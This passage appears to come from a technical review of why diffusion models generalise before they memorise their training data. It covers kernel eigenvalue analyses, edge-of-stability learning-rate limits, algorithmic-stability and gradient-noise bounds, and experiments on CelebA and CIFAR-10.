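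The researchers checked the result numerically with d = 100, p = 6,400 and training sets of n = 400 to 3,200 points. In the first phase, training and test loss fell together, and the learned score approached the true score, with a remaining error roughly proportional to √(d/n). In the second phase, which began at the time predicted from the smallest relevant eigenvalue, the training loss kept falling while the test loss rose.

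The time before overfitting is exactly proportional to n only when p is far larger than n. At low noise, the formula for the small eigenvalues puts their lower edge at a constant times (1 − √(p/n))². This factor is 9 when p = 16n and 1 when p = 4n, so quadrupling the training set from p/16 to p/4 examples would delay overfitting about ninefold rather than fourfold. As n approaches p, the model also begins to lack the capacity to fit the examples, which limits memorisation in a different way.

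### A bound for a wider class of kernels

The random-feature calculation relies on Gaussian data and a particular network. Favero and colleagues found an argument that needs neither. It requires only a fixed kernel that depends on the distance r between two inputs and behaves near r = 0 as

K(r) = K(0) − c r^ν + smaller terms

The exponent ν describes how sharply the kernel peaks. It is 1 for the NTK of a network with ReLU units, which output max(0, x), and 2 for random-feature kernels.

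To probe how fast such a kernel can learn the field around one training point, they define a test function that they call a scorelet:

φᵢ(x) = u · (x − xᵢ) × cutoff(‖x − xᵢ‖/σ)

Here u is any direction of length 1, and the cutoff removes everything beyond a distance of order σ. A scorelet therefore has the same shape as one component of the inward-pointing field. The quantity to calculate is

R = ⟨φᵢ, Tφᵢ⟩ / ⟨φᵢ, φᵢ⟩

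where the brackets are averages over the noised training data. R is a weighted average of the eigenvalues of all the modes that make up the scorelet.

The denominator is an average over single points. Only the noised copies of xᵢ, a fraction 1/n of the data, fall where the scorelet is not zero, and its squared size there is of order σ². The denominator is therefore of order σ²/n. The numerator is an average over pairs of points, and both must lie near xᵢ, which gives a factor 1/n². If the kernel were constant over this small region, the positive and negative halves of the scorelet would cancel exactly. What remains comes from the drop in the kernel between points about σ apart, which is of order σ^ν, so the numerator is of order σ^(2+ν)/n². Dividing gives

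R ≈ C σ^ν/n, and therefore τ_mem is at least of order n/σ^ν

with a constant C that depends on the kernel and the dimension. Doubling n doubles the bound for any ν. Halving σ doubles it when ν = 1 and quadruples it when ν = 2.

The modes that make up the population score behave differently. As n grows, their eigenvalues settle to fixed values, with deviations of order 1/√n, so the time needed to learn them does not depend on n. (If the population score has components at arbitrarily small eigenvalues, this holds for learning it to any fixed accuracy.)

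Strictly, 1/R is a lower bound only on the learning time of the slowest mode in the scorelet, but most of the scorelet also needs a time at least proportional to n. Because no eigenvalue is negative, at most a tenth of the scorelet's squared weight can lie on modes with eigenvalues of 10R or more. Otherwise the weighted average of the eigenvalues would exceed R. The remaining nine tenths or more therefore takes at least 1/(10R) to learn, which is also proportional to n. This is a lower bound, so learning could take much longer.

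Favero and colleagues measured when training and test loss separated in a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 8,192 units, trained on Gaussian data in 64 dimensions. With 128 training points, this time grew as 1/σ, as the bound predicts for ν = 1. At a fixed noise level, it grew in proportion to n. The bound therefore gives the actual time up to a constant factor in this network.

### Repeated noising creates the slow modes

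Urfin and colleagues traced the slow modes to the repeated noising of each example in diffusion training, which ordinary regression lacks. As in the double-descent experiments, each of the n examples has m fixed noised copies, so m = 1 is ordinary regression and a large m approximates real diffusion training.

In the lazy regime, the kernel values between all pairs of the nm noised points determine the whole course of training. These values form the Gram matrix, and gradient flow learns a mode with eigenvalue λ in a time of about nm/(dλ). For n much larger than d, the matrix has two groups of d eigenvalues that affect the learned score:

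- The first group has eigenvalues of order nm/d. Its modes follow the principal directions of the data, as in an ordinary regression.
- The second group has eigenvalues of order m. Its modes contain the part of the noise that distinguishes the copies of one example from each other.

The second group exists because noised copies of the same example are more similar to each other than to copies of other examples, which adds a term to the matrix. To fit these modes, the network must respond correctly to the small differences between copies of the same example, so it must learn the steep field around that example. With m = 1, each example has only one copy, so the second group disappears.

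Putting the eigenvalues into the formula for the learning time gives 1 for the first group and n/d for the second. The number of copies m cancels. For d = 1,000 and m = 8, up to constant factors:

| n | First eigenvalues (nm/d) | Second eigenvalues (m) | τ_gen | τ_mem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 40 | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 80 | 8 | 1 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 800 | 8 | 1 | 100 |

Adding training data raises the first group of eigenvalues and leaves the second unchanged. Because the loss is an average, both groups are divided by nm, so the training time for the first group stays constant while the time for the second grows. With 10,000 examples, the model would need about ten times as much training to reach τ_mem as to reach τ_gen.

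The CelebA images have d = 1,024 pixels, and the ratio of the two measured times, 300n steps to 100,000 steps, is about 3n/d. This roughly agrees with the theory, which is encouraging, but the agreement may be partly luck, because the theory leaves out constant factors and real images vary strongly in far fewer directions than they have pixels.

A training set much larger than d² lets the kernel learn more than means and covariances. For n between d^k and d^(k+1), Urfin and colleagues show that it learns polynomial structure of degrees 1 to k, reaching degree q at a time of order d^(q−1). Memorisation still comes at n/d. With d = 1,000 and n = 10 million, the model would learn the linear structure at time 1, the quadratic structure at time 1,000 and the sample-specific modes at time 10,000. Memorisation would then come 10,000 times later than the first stage but only 10 times later than the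 last useful one. If "good samples" requires the finest structure that the model can learn from the data, the useful window is much narrower than a factor of n/d.

The same paper separates the test error into variance, which comes from differences between training sets, and bias, which remains after averaging over training sets. In this model, if training stops at the best moment, ten times more data reduces the squared bias about a hundredfold and the variance about tenfold. If training runs to the end, more data still reduces the variance tenfold but does not reduce the bias, which grows as 1/σ⁴ at low noise. This lasting bias does not occur when m = 1.

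An earlier theory of early stopping, from Han, Razaviyayn and Xu's *Neural Network-Based Score Estimation in Diffusion Models* (2024), covers only that easier case. They were the first to apply the NTK to diffusion models, using a two-layer ReLU network that predicts the clean example from a noisy one. They split the network's error into four parts: how well the kernel can represent the target, how closely the network follows the kernel, the effect of replacing the true target with one the kernel can represent, and the error that depends on the stopping time. For the last part, they use the eigenvalues to calculate how much of the label noise the kernel could have fitted by a given step, and stop training when this passes a threshold. The error then falls as n^(−(d+1)/(d+3)). The conference version assumed that a suitable stopping rule exists, and a version from April 2026 gives an explicit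 one.

Their training procedure noises each example exactly once, at one random noise level, so the stopping rule protects against fitting random label errors. This is the m = 1 case in Urfin and colleagues' notation, where the modes that lead to copying are absent. The guarantee also requires a network width of at least n^26 times a polynomial in d, which is more than 10^78 hidden units for n = 1,000. The result proves that early stopping can give accurate scores in principle, but it can't explain why ordinary networks delay copying.

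### Removing the slow modes

If the second group of eigenvalues causes copying, a model without it should not copy. Urfin and colleagues tested this in two ways.

The first test is the CelebA experiment, which kept only the r modes with the largest eigenvalues in an infinitely wide network's solution. The test loss was lowest near r = n, where the first group of eigenvalues ends for these images. With 3,072 photographs and eight noised copies of each, the models with intermediate r generated faces that differed from the corresponding training images in gender, hairstyle and accessories. The model with all 24,576 modes reproduced the corresponding training image in every sample shown.

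This test probably produces more copying than normal use would, because the sampler started from the same noise patterns that the researchers used in training. It still shows that, in this kernel model, the modes with small eigenvalues are necessary for copying but not for generating good samples.

The second test used an ordinary U-Net of finite width, trained on 256 CelebA images with eight noised copies each. The researchers added an L2 penalty, a term in the loss proportional to the sum of the squared parameters. In the lazy regime, a penalty of strength γ reduces a mode with eigenvalue λ to a fraction λ/(λ + γ) of its full size. A mode keeps 91 per cent of its size if its eigenvalue is ten times γ, and 9 per cent if its eigenvalue is a tenth of γ. The researchers set γ equal to the n-th largest eigenvalue, at the boundary between the two groups, and updated it as the kernel changed during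 training.

The L2 penalty reduced the share of samples that were copies after 10,000 steps from about half to none, without worsening the test loss. This is stronger evidence than the truncation test, because the network's parameters moved freely and its kernel changed. But the penalty acts on every parameter, and the formula for its effect on each mode is only approximate outside the lazy regime, so the penalty may have suppressed copying partly in other ways. The experiment also covers only one small training set and one length of training.

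### From a fixed kernel to a real network

The kernels of practical networks change as the networks learn features of the data, so the calculations above, which assume the lazy regime, do not cover them. The direct evidence that the mechanism still operates comes from two experiments. Urfin and colleagues tracked the Gram matrix of the U-Net trained on 256 images while the share of copies among its outputs rose from 0 to 86 per cent. Individual eigenvalues moved up and down, but the gap between the two groups remained and became sharper than at the start. Favero and colleagues repeated their experiment on the one-hidden-layer network with starting weights that let it learn features. The time at which the losses separated still grew in proportion to n and to 1/σ.

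Some results from early training fit the linear theory less well. Wang and Pehlevan confirmed their law, that learning time is inversely proportional to variance, in a U-Net made of fully connected layers, but in convolutional U-Nets many modes appeared rapidly and almost simultaneously. They attribute this to local convolution, in which each unit takes input from only a small patch of the image. A practical image model may therefore learn the parts of the population score in a different order from the one the linear theory predicts. This is consistent with the delay in copying, which depends on the gap between the population modes and the sample-specific ones, and the U-Net that kept its gap was also convolutional.

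Kernel theory also greatly overestimates how much data a real network needs. In Wang, Finn and Liu's experiment with grids of 36 pixels, the hardest rule the models learned linked groups of six pixels. Working out one pixel from the other five involves a product of five values, which is a polynomial of degree 5. A kernel of the kind Urfin and colleagues analyse would need more than 36⁵ examples (about 60 million) to learn this rule. With only 4,096 examples, the transformer learned it before starting to copy. Feature learning must account for much of that difference. The kernel argument is therefore a better guide to how τ_mem grows with n than to the value of τ_gen or the smallest training set that gives a useful window.

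All three derivations of the dependence on n fix a single noise level, but one network normally handles every noise level with the same parameters. The scorelet bound is ten times as large at σ = 0.01 as at σ = 0.1 when ν = 1, and a hundred times as large when ν = 2. A network may therefore fit the empirical score at moderate noise long before it does at low noise. Whether the samples are copies depends on the sampler's whole path through these levels, and none of the derivations combines the separate learning times into one predicted τ_mem.

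The theories predict when the test loss rises, which in the CelebA runs happened some time before the first copies appeared. Urfin and colleagues point out that, in their high-dimensional setting, a kernel can fully reproduce the training examples only if n grows faster than any power of d. With less data, it learns only an approximation of the empirical score. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues, who average over the noise exactly instead of using a fixed number of noised copies, likewise divide lazy training into phases of generalisation, overfitting and finally memorisation. The two groups agree on the overall picture, so it probably doesn't result from using a finite number of noised copies.

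Gradient flow assumes extremely small steps. With such steps, a network with enough capacity eventually learns every mode, however small its eigenvalue, so the only protection against copying is the time this takes. Real training uses a finite learning rate, and gradient descent with large steps cannot settle at a minimum where the loss curves too steeply.

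## Large learning rates and solutions that are too sharp to reach

Wu and colleagues argue that the minimum at which a network reproduces the empirical score is too sharp for SGD to settle in unless the learning rate falls towards zero. If they are right, large enough steps would prevent a model from copying its training data exactly, even with unlimited training.

### Why steep minima are unstable

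Suppose the loss depends on a single parameter θ and equals ½aθ², so that its minimum is at 0 and its curvature is a. A gradient step with learning rate η gives

new θ = θ − ηaθ = (1 − ηa)θ

Every step multiplies the error by 1 − ηa. When a is between 1/η and 2/η, this factor lies between −1 and 0, so the parameter jumps across the minimum each time but lands closer to it. When a exceeds 2/η, the factor is below −1 and each jump lands farther away.

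With many parameters, the curvature depends on the direction. The Hessian is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. On a quadratic loss, gradient descent moves along each of its eigenvectors independently, and the matching eigenvalue is the curvature in that direction. One direction with a curvature above 2/η is enough to make training diverge, so stability depends on the largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, use a quadratic with curvatures of 20 and 1 as an example:

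| Learning rate η | Limit 2/η | Factor per step, curvature 20 | Factor per step, curvature 1 | Error in the steep direction after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 22.2 | −0.8 | 0.91 | 1% of its initial size |
| 0.11 | 18.2 | −1.2 | 0.89 | 38 times its initial size |

A neural network's loss is not quadratic, but close to a minimum a quadratic usually approximates it well. A minimum is linearly stable if training on this approximation, started within some small distance ε of the minimum, stays within ε of it on average. For the networks that Wu and colleagues study, every linearly stable minimum satisfies

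sharpness ≤ 2/(mη)

where m is the number of hidden units. The m appears because each of their updates is mη times the gradient, the usual scaling for a network whose output is an average over m units.

### What happens at the limit

Cohen and colleagues tested whether such a limit holds in real networks. They trained image classifiers by full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole training set at every step, and found that the sharpness tends to rise throughout training. In one convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with extremely small steps, it rose from 6.3 to a peak of about 2,228. With ordinary step sizes, the sharpness rose only to 2/η and then stayed at or just above that value, while the loss kept falling despite occasional spikes. They called this regime the edge of stability. When they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through a run, the sharpness immediately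 began to rise again until it reached the new limit, which implies that the higher learning rate had been holding it down.

Training on a quadratic loss would diverge in this situation, but a network's curvature changes with its parameters. In *Edge Flow*, Marion (2026) models how this prevents divergence. Once the sharpness passes 2/η, the parameters bounce between the two sides of a steep valley with growing amplitude. The average gradient across the two sides then contains an extra term, proportional to the square of the amplitude, that pushes the parameters towards regions of lower curvature. The bouncing dies down, the sharpness rises again, and the cycle repeats.

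### From a steep score to a sharp minimum

Wu and colleagues apply the stability limit to a two-layer ReLU network that learns the score of one-dimensional data at one noise level:

s(y) = (1/m) Σₖ vₖ max(0, ±y + bₖ)

Training adjusts the outer weights vₖ and the offsets bₖ, while the signs keep their random initial values. Each unit adds one kink to the function, a point where the slope changes by |vₖ|/m, and the function is straight between kinks.

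To measure how much a score bends, they use a weighted total variation of its derivative:

V(s) = ∫ |s″(y)| π(y) dy

V adds up all changes in the slope, upwards or downwards, so a straight line has V = 0. The weight π(y) is largest near the middle of the data and zero beyond the outermost training points. It is the smaller of two quantities, averaged over the noise. The first is the square of the share of training points to the left of y, multiplied by the mean distance of those points from y. The second is the same calculation for the points to the right.

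**The empirical score bends sharply.** Its slope is about −1/σ² at each training point but of order 1/σ⁴ halfway between two neighbours. If Δ is the smallest gap between neighbouring training points and σ is well below Δ, then

V(s_emp) ≥ μ³nΔ³/(4,096 σ⁴)

In the earlier example with points at −1 and +1 and σ = 0.1, V is about 4,600.

A network can have a very low loss without matching these steep rises, because at low noise almost no noised example lands halfway between two training points. But it still has to bend. Around each training point it must slope downwards at roughly −1/σ², so that it pulls noisy values back from both sides. It is then negative just to the right of one point and positive just to the left of the next, so it must rise somewhere between them. The slope therefore changes by an amount of order 1/σ² in every gap. For any network with a loss of at most 1/(16nσ²), and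 for Δ ≥ 8σ/μ, this gives

V(s) ≥ μn²Δ/(2,048 σ²)

**A flat minimum can represent only limited bending.** Consider a unit that makes a large kink and is active for many noised examples. A small change in its offset alters the output for all those examples in proportion to vₖ, and a small change in vₖ alters it in proportion to the unit's activation. When the loss is low, this sensitivity to the parameters largely determines the Hessian. Wu and colleagues prove that

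sharpness ≥ (4/m) V(s) − terms that vanish as the loss goes to zero

Combining this with the stability limit 2/(mη) removes m and leaves

V(s) ≤ 1/(2η) + terms that vanish as the loss goes to zero

The main term does not depend on the network's width, and doubling the learning rate halves the amount of bending a stable minimum can have. In the two-point example, a network that reproduced the empirical score would be stable only at learning rates below about 0.0001.

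**The two requirements conflict at low noise.** A low loss needs V to be of order 1/σ² or more, while stability limits V to the order of 1/η. Both can hold only if η is at most of order σ². The theorem says that when σ is small enough for the given data and

η > 4,096 σ²/(μn²Δ)

every linearly stable minimum has an excess risk greater than

1.9 n⁵μ³Δ³/(2³⁶ A⁴σ⁴)

The excess risk is the mean squared distance between the learned score and the empirical score, averaged over noised training examples. A is the maximum allowed size of the outer weights. The result does not involve the number of training steps.

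### How much the theorem rules out

For 20 points spaced 0.1 apart, with σ = 0.001 and μ close to 1, the theorem applies to any learning rate above about 0.0001, which many training runs exceed. But the minimum excess risk it guarantees is below 10⁻⁶⁷. It is this small because the network needs a weight limit A of order 1/σ⁶ to represent the empirical score, which makes the guarantee proportional to σ²⁰. For comparison, a score of zero everywhere would have a loss of 1/σ², or one million.

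A network with an excess risk of 10⁻⁶⁷ would copy its training data perfectly. The true gap may be much larger, since the proof uses loose estimates at several points. But the theorem shows only that SGD cannot settle on the exact minimiser, not that the solutions it can settle on generate anything new.

The result also doesn't explain why more data delays copying. For n points drawn uniformly from an interval of length a, the smallest gap Δ is of order a/n², so n cancels from the threshold for η. The proof requires σ to be at most μΔ/8, so the range of noise levels it covers shrinks as 1/n². Wu and colleagues say that the effects of n and the dimension are unclear.

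The stability analysis uses linearised updates, so it describes training only near a minimum. It doesn't show where training goes instead, or how long the parameters might stay near a copying solution before leaving. It also assumes that no outer weight is exactly at its limit A and that the loss has second derivatives at the minimum. ReLU networks often violate the second assumption in ordinary regression, because training tends to place their kinks exactly on data points. In score matching, averaging over the noise smooths the loss, and Wu and colleagues prove that the second derivatives exist everywhere.

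This result is weaker for most practical models, which predict the noise instead of the score. The noise is σ times as large as the score, and repeating the calculation for a network that predicts it gives a threshold of order σ instead of σ². In the example with 20 points, this raises the minimum learning rate from 0.0001 to about 0.1.

The effect comes from the step size, not the randomness of SGD. Wu and colleagues show that the same proof works for full gradient descent on the loss averaged over all possible noise, where every gradient is exact. The learning rate can also vary during training, as long as it never falls below some positive value, which then replaces η in the bound. Many training schedules reduce the learning rate almost to zero by the end, and the theorem then gives little or no guarantee against memorisation.

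### Experiments with small networks

Wu and colleagues tested the prediction with two-layer ReLU networks of 1,000 hidden units. In the simplest experiment, they trained on 20 draws from a one-dimensional standard normal distribution, using learning rates of 0.5, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01. They made more passes through the data at lower learning rates, up to 200,000 at 0.01, which kept the learning rate times the number of steps roughly constant. If training followed gradient flow, only that product would matter, and all the runs would end at about the same score.

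The learned score came closer to the empirical score as the learning rate fell, and over 30 repetitions the excess risk was higher at larger learning rates. The pattern was the same for ten-dimensional data. The researchers also measured the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at the end of training and found flatter solutions at larger learning rates, as the theory predicts. For this width, the stability limit 2/(mη) falls from 0.2 at η = 0.01 to 0.004 at η = 0.5.

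These runs are far from meeting the theorem's conditions. At one of the noise levels, σ = 0.57 with μ = 0.81, the proof requires every pair of training points to be at least 5.6 apart. Among 20 draws from a standard normal distribution, the closest two are typically about 0.01 apart. The results suggest that the effect is more general than the theorem, but they don't test the theorem's threshold.

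The next experiment trained a complete diffusion model on ten points from a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 2. With a learning rate of 0.05 and a million passes, the generated points lay close to the training points. With a learning rate of 2 and 20,000 passes, they spread out and looked more like the true distribution. Measured by learning rate times number of passes, the low-rate run received 25 per cent more training (50,000 against 40,000), but that difference seems too small to explain the contrast.

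The high learning rate succeeded partly because the data were Gaussian. A network that can learn only a nearly linear score produces samples that are close to Gaussian. As the learning rate rose, the samples did approach a Gaussian fitted to the ten training points, which in this case is close to the true distribution. On photographs, the same restriction would produce blurred averages, and Wu and colleagues note that their results do not guarantee better samples at larger learning rates.

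Wu and colleagues then fixed the learning rate at 0.5 and varied the dimension from 2 to 1,000, with three training runs at each value. In higher dimensions the samples resembled the training points less and again approached a fitted Gaussian. They attribute this to random points lying farther apart in high dimensions, because the theorem's threshold falls as the spacing Δ grows. However, every run lasted 50,000 passes. If the network learns the fields around individual points more slowly in high dimensions, unfinished training could produce the same result.

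The evidence for image models is less direct. In *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how sharply the loss curves when the input image changes, rather than the parameters. In models trained on faces and on ImageNet, this curvature increased on the training images as copying increased, although on the faces it had begun to rise before any copies appeared. The finding fits the premise that copying requires a more sharply bending function, but it doesn't show that the copying solutions are too sharp in parameter space for SGD to reach.

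### Models do copy at ordinary learning rates

Bonnaire and colleagues object that models trained with a finite learning rate still change from generalising to copying when the training set is small enough, so they conclude that the main cause of the change "lies elsewhere". For example, their own U-Net, trained on 1,024 faces with momentum and a fixed learning rate of 0.01, copied almost half the time by the end of the run. For plain gradient descent, this learning rate limits the sharpness to 200, and the formulas that Cohen and colleagues derive for momentum change the limit by less than a factor of two. Whatever the exact limit was in that run, it did not prevent the network from reaching a solution that copied heavily.

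The theorem and this observation can both be true, because a model can copy without learning the empirical score exactly. For instance, with training points at −1 and +1, a sample at 0.6 counts as a copy under the usual distance-ratio test, because it is 0.4 from one point and 1.6 from the other. A network could also match the empirical score closely at moderate noise, where the score is smoother, and fail to match it only at very low noise, when the sampler has already moved close to one training example.

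This reply defends the theorem but makes it less useful as an explanation. If networks can copy heavily at learning rates in normal use, the stability limit is probably not the main reason ordinary diffusion models produce new images. Marion and Wu, who proved the theorem with two others, now favour the training-time view and point out that stability describes the solution at the end of training, not the path towards it.

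A large learning rate may still help before training reaches a minimum. Marion and Wu found that larger learning rates delayed copying on CIFAR-10, once they adjusted training time for the larger steps, and produced better samples before copying began. Linear stability can't explain either effect, because the networks were still far from converging. Marion and Wu suggest that a theory of the whole training path, including the edge of stability, might explain both.

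Those CIFAR-10 models were also trained with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step according to the size of its recent gradients. In *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) found that Adam limits only the sharpness measured after this rescaling, to 38/η at a common momentum setting. The ordinary sharpness usually keeps rising, so networks trained with Adam can enter sharp regions that plain gradient descent can't. Because the theorem's bound doesn't apply to these networks, copying by one of them isn't evidence against the theorem, nor can the theorem explain why others don't copy.

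For SGD, the limit 2/(mη) may be too high. It is derived from the average step, but random variation between batches can make a minimum unstable even when the average step would not. Agarwala and Pennington (2024), in *High dimensional analysis reveals conservative sharpening and a stochastic edge of stability*, found a separate limit caused by this variation at small batch sizes. It depends on the sum of the NTK's eigenvalues, not on the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, so many moderately steep directions can together destabilise a minimum that would be stable under full-batch gradient descent.

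## Gradient noise and the influence of a single example

Random variation between gradient steps may also protect against copying by limiting how much any one training example affects the learned score. To copy an example, a network must learn a steep field around it, and only that example or a duplicate can produce that field. If training without the example would have given nearly the same score, the network isn't copying it.

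### Swapping one example

Learning theorists measure this influence by changing one training example and seeing how much the learned function changes, an approach called algorithmic stability. *Implicit Regularisation in Diffusion Models* (Farghly, Rebeschini and colleagues, 2026) adapts this approach to diffusion models. It is a separate paper from the one on benign overfitting.

Train a model on n examples and call its score s. Then replace one example with a fresh draw x′ from the same distribution, train again and call the new score s′. The training procedure is score stable with constant ε if

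E ‖s(y, σ) − s′(y, σ)‖² ≤ ε²

where y is a noised copy of x′, and E averages over the training set, x′, the noise and the noise levels. The comparison takes place around x′, which only the second model saw in training.

Training is random, so two runs would differ even on identical data. The definition therefore pairs the runs' random choices, such as starting weights, batches and noise draws, in whatever way brings the two scores closest. Such a pairing is called a coupling.

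The constant ε limits the gap between training and test loss. The test loss is the average loss of s on x′, which s has not seen. The training loss equals, on average, the loss of s′ on x′, because x′ is a typical member of the second training set. Both losses use the same inputs and targets, so they can differ only as far as the two scores do:

|√(test loss) − √(training loss)| ≤ ε

with both losses averaged over training sets. If the training loss is 100 and ε is 1, the test loss is at most 11² = 121.

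The exact minimiser is very unstable. Suppose x′ lies 0.5 from its nearest neighbour in the first training set, no other example is nearly as close, and σ = 0.1. Around x′, the empirical score for the second training set points to x′ and the score for the first points to the neighbour, so they differ by 0.5/σ² = 50. At σ = 0.05 they differ by 200. A proof that ε is far below these values would show that training does not end at the empirical score.

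### One example in a run of SGD

The first result of Farghly and colleagues on SGD covers training with two common additions. Gradient clipping shortens any gradient longer than C to length C, and weight decay shrinks all parameters slightly at every step. If γ is the strength of the decay, each step is

new θ = (1 − ηγ)θ − η · clip(gradient)

The learning rate must be at most η₀/k at step k.

Two coupled runs stay identical until a batch first contains the swapped example. A batch of b examples contains it with probability b/n, so this takes n/b steps on average, or about 390 steps for n = 50,000 and b = 128. Clipping ensures that a single step separates the runs by at most 2ηC. Later steps can widen the separation, because the runs now compute their gradients at different parameters, but this effect weakens as the learning rate falls. After τ steps,

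ε² ≤ A b τ^a / n

where A and a do not depend on n or τ, and a is at least 0 and below 1. The squared constant falls as 1/n, so ε itself, which bounds the gap, falls as 1/√n. Ten times more data lowers the bound by a factor of about 3.2, while longer training raises it (unless a = 0, which requires strong weight decay).

If n doubles, training can run at least twice as long before the bound returns to its old value. This is consistent with a memorisation time that grows in proportion to n. But the proof needs unrealistic learning rates. At η₀/k, the rates over a million steps add up to only about 14η₀, the same total as 14 steps at the initial rate. The proof also needs batches much smaller than the training set.

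### Why denoising gradients are noisy

In ordinary regression, the gradient varies mainly with which examples are in the batch, but in diffusion training it also varies with the randomly drawn noise level and noise vector.

Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, measured the effect of these draws in a robot controller trained by flow matching, a close relative of diffusion in which the network learns the velocity that carries noise to data. Even with 15 draws per observation, they caused 21 per cent of the gradient variance. The choice of observations caused 42 per cent and their random augmentation 38 per cent. By the paper's formula, using a single draw per observation would raise the share from the draws to about 80 per cent.

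The effect is strongest at low noise. According to *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), the variance of the denoising target, averaged over noisy inputs, is about d/σ² when the data have a density. For CIFAR-10 images at σ = 0.01, that is about 31 million. Developers can remove the factor 1/σ² by training the network to predict the noise instead of the score, and can also average over several draws per example. *Differentially Private Diffusion Models* (2022) proves that averaging over k draws divides the variance of the loss estimate for a given example by k.

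### Noise that makes training forget

Noisy gradients require long training runs, so a bound that grows with τ has limited use. For their second result, Farghly and colleagues replace the real gradient noise with Gaussian noise of the same covariance and prove a bound that stops growing as τ increases.

The proof uses a different coupling. Along the line between the two runs, the random step in one run is the mirror image of the random step in the other. The distance between them then changes at random and can shrink to nothing, while weight decay stops them from drifting far apart. In a suitable measure of distance, the runs approach each other on average, so training gradually forgets which of the two examples it saw. The bound has the form

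ε² ≤ (A/n) · E · min(T, E), with E = exp(c k b C²/(ηγ²))

Here T is the sum of the learning rates so far, η is the smallest of them, and c depends on the network, the data and the noise levels. A no longer depends on T, though it does depend on the batch size and the number of draws. Once T exceeds E, further training does not raise the bound.

The upper bound can be extremely high. If the exponent in E is 10, E² is about 5 × 10⁸, so n would have to be in the hundreds of millions to offset it. Doubling the batch size or halving the learning rate raises the exponent to 20 and E² to about 2 × 10¹⁷. The Gaussian approximation is also most accurate when k is large, which is when the noise is weakest and the bound is highest.

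The proof also assumes that gradient noise never falls below a fixed strength in any direction that changes the score, whatever the parameter values. This is most doubtful at the copying solution, where the network matches the empirical score. At noise levels where one training example dominates, such a network makes no error on any draw, so those draws produce no gradient noise. Any gradient noise would have to come from higher noise levels, where several examples contribute to the score.

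### Regularisation without SGD

Farghly and colleagues identify two other sources of regularisation, neither of which depends on the optimiser. One is the noising itself, which makes copies of different examples overlap, so the other examples constrain the score around x′. For a model that exactly minimises the training loss within some class of functions, using noise levels down to a positive minimum σ_min, they derive a bound containing the factor σ_min^(−d′), where d′ is the intrinsic dimension of the data. For d′ = 20, this factor is about a million at σ_min = 0.5 but 10²⁰ at σ_min = 0.1, so the guarantee is useful only at fairly high noise.

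The sampler is the other source of stability. With coarse steps, it never uses the score at the lowest noise levels, and developers often train only at the levels it uses. Coarser steps therefore improve stability, but the sampler follows its path less accurately. In a toy experiment with 40 points from a one-dimensional Gaussian, Farghly and colleagues ran the sampler with the empirical score. As they made the steps coarser, or stopped the sampler earlier, the distance between the generated and true distributions first fell and then rose. They used no network, so the benefit came entirely from sampling.

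### Counting the information in each step

In *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models*, Dupuis, Shariatian and colleagues (2025) bound the same gap by how much can be learned about the training data from the parameters. They first split the learned score's error into three parts: its distance from the empirical score, the gap between test and training loss, and a term that depends only on the data and is zero or negative on average. If a model matches the empirical score, the distance is zero and the gap has to account for the whole error.

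Their clearest result concerns stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is SGD with extra Gaussian noise of variance 2η/β added to each parameter at every step. A large gradient step reveals more about the data, and more noise hides it better. The squared length of the step divided by the noise variance is

η²‖g‖² / (2η/β) = βη‖g‖²/2

where g is the gradient. Without weight decay, and leaving out a term for the confidence level, the bound on the gap is proportional to the square root of this ratio summed over all steps and divided by n. Weight decay reduces the weight of early steps exponentially, so here too training forgets.

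Dupuis and colleagues tested the bound on a mixture of nine Gaussians in four dimensions, with full batches, several learning rates and ten random seeds. A simplified version, based on the average squared gradient, gave values larger than the measured gap but correlated well with it, especially when the added noise was weak.

They then trained image models with Adam on photographs of flowers and butterflies, varying the learning rate and batch size. The theorem doesn't apply to Adam, which adds no Gaussian noise, so they used the batch size times the average squared gradient over the last 200 steps as a rough substitute. It correlated very well with the gap. The total length of the shortest network of lines joining the parameter settings visited late in training also correlated very well with the gap. This quantity comes from a related bound that does cover Adam. On MNIST, a set of handwritten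 digits, the correlation was strong for most settings and depended on how far training had converged.

These correlations don't show that noise caused the smaller gaps, because learning rate and batch size also change how closely a model fits its training data in a fixed run, which affects the gap.

### What an upper bound can explain

A small upper bound guarantees a small gap, but the gap can also be small when the bound is large, so a bound that rises as the noise falls does not show that the gap rises too. Under their assumptions, these bounds therefore prove that gradient noise can be enough to limit the influence of an example, but not that it is what prevents copying in ordinary training runs.

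A small gap also doesn't guarantee good samples. In an earlier, longer version of the stability paper, Farghly, Rebeschini and colleagues (2025) describe a procedure that ignores the data and picks a score at random from a complex class. Two coupled runs can pick the same score, which makes both ε and the gap zero, but the samples may still be worthless.

Marion and Wu object more broadly to judging generative models by the gap between training and test performance. In their CIFAR-10 runs, generated images stayed almost equally far from the training set and the test set, as measured by FID or a similar statistic, even as the model began to copy training images. Test loss is no substitute because it correlates poorly with image quality.

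Stability bounds are also averages over examples. A few unusual images could affect the score around themselves strongly while ε stayed small.

### Measuring the influence directly

In *Background Gradients Shape Memorization in Flow Matching*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment much like the coupling in these proofs. They trained pairs of models on CIFAR-10 from the same starting state and with the same random draws. Both models in a pair trained on the same images, except that one also trained on ten target images, one per class, so the difference between their parameters measured the targets' influence.

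How long that influence lasted depended on the other images. In a related test, the training set contained 400 other images of each target's class, counting repeats. When these were 25 images repeated 16 times, the model reproduced 80.7 per cent of the targets at least once. When they were 400 different images, it reproduced 18.0 per cent. (A generated image counted as a copy if the target was its nearest reference image of that class and lay closer than 99 per cent of held-out images lie to theirs.)

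To find the cause, Yin and colleagues measured how the targets' influence changed the gradient on the other images. They then applied the change from the varied set while training on the repetitive set, which lowered the share of generated images that copied a target from 2.52 to 1.60 per cent. The reverse exchange raised the share from 0.44 to 1.25 per cent. Random changes of the same size had smaller effects.

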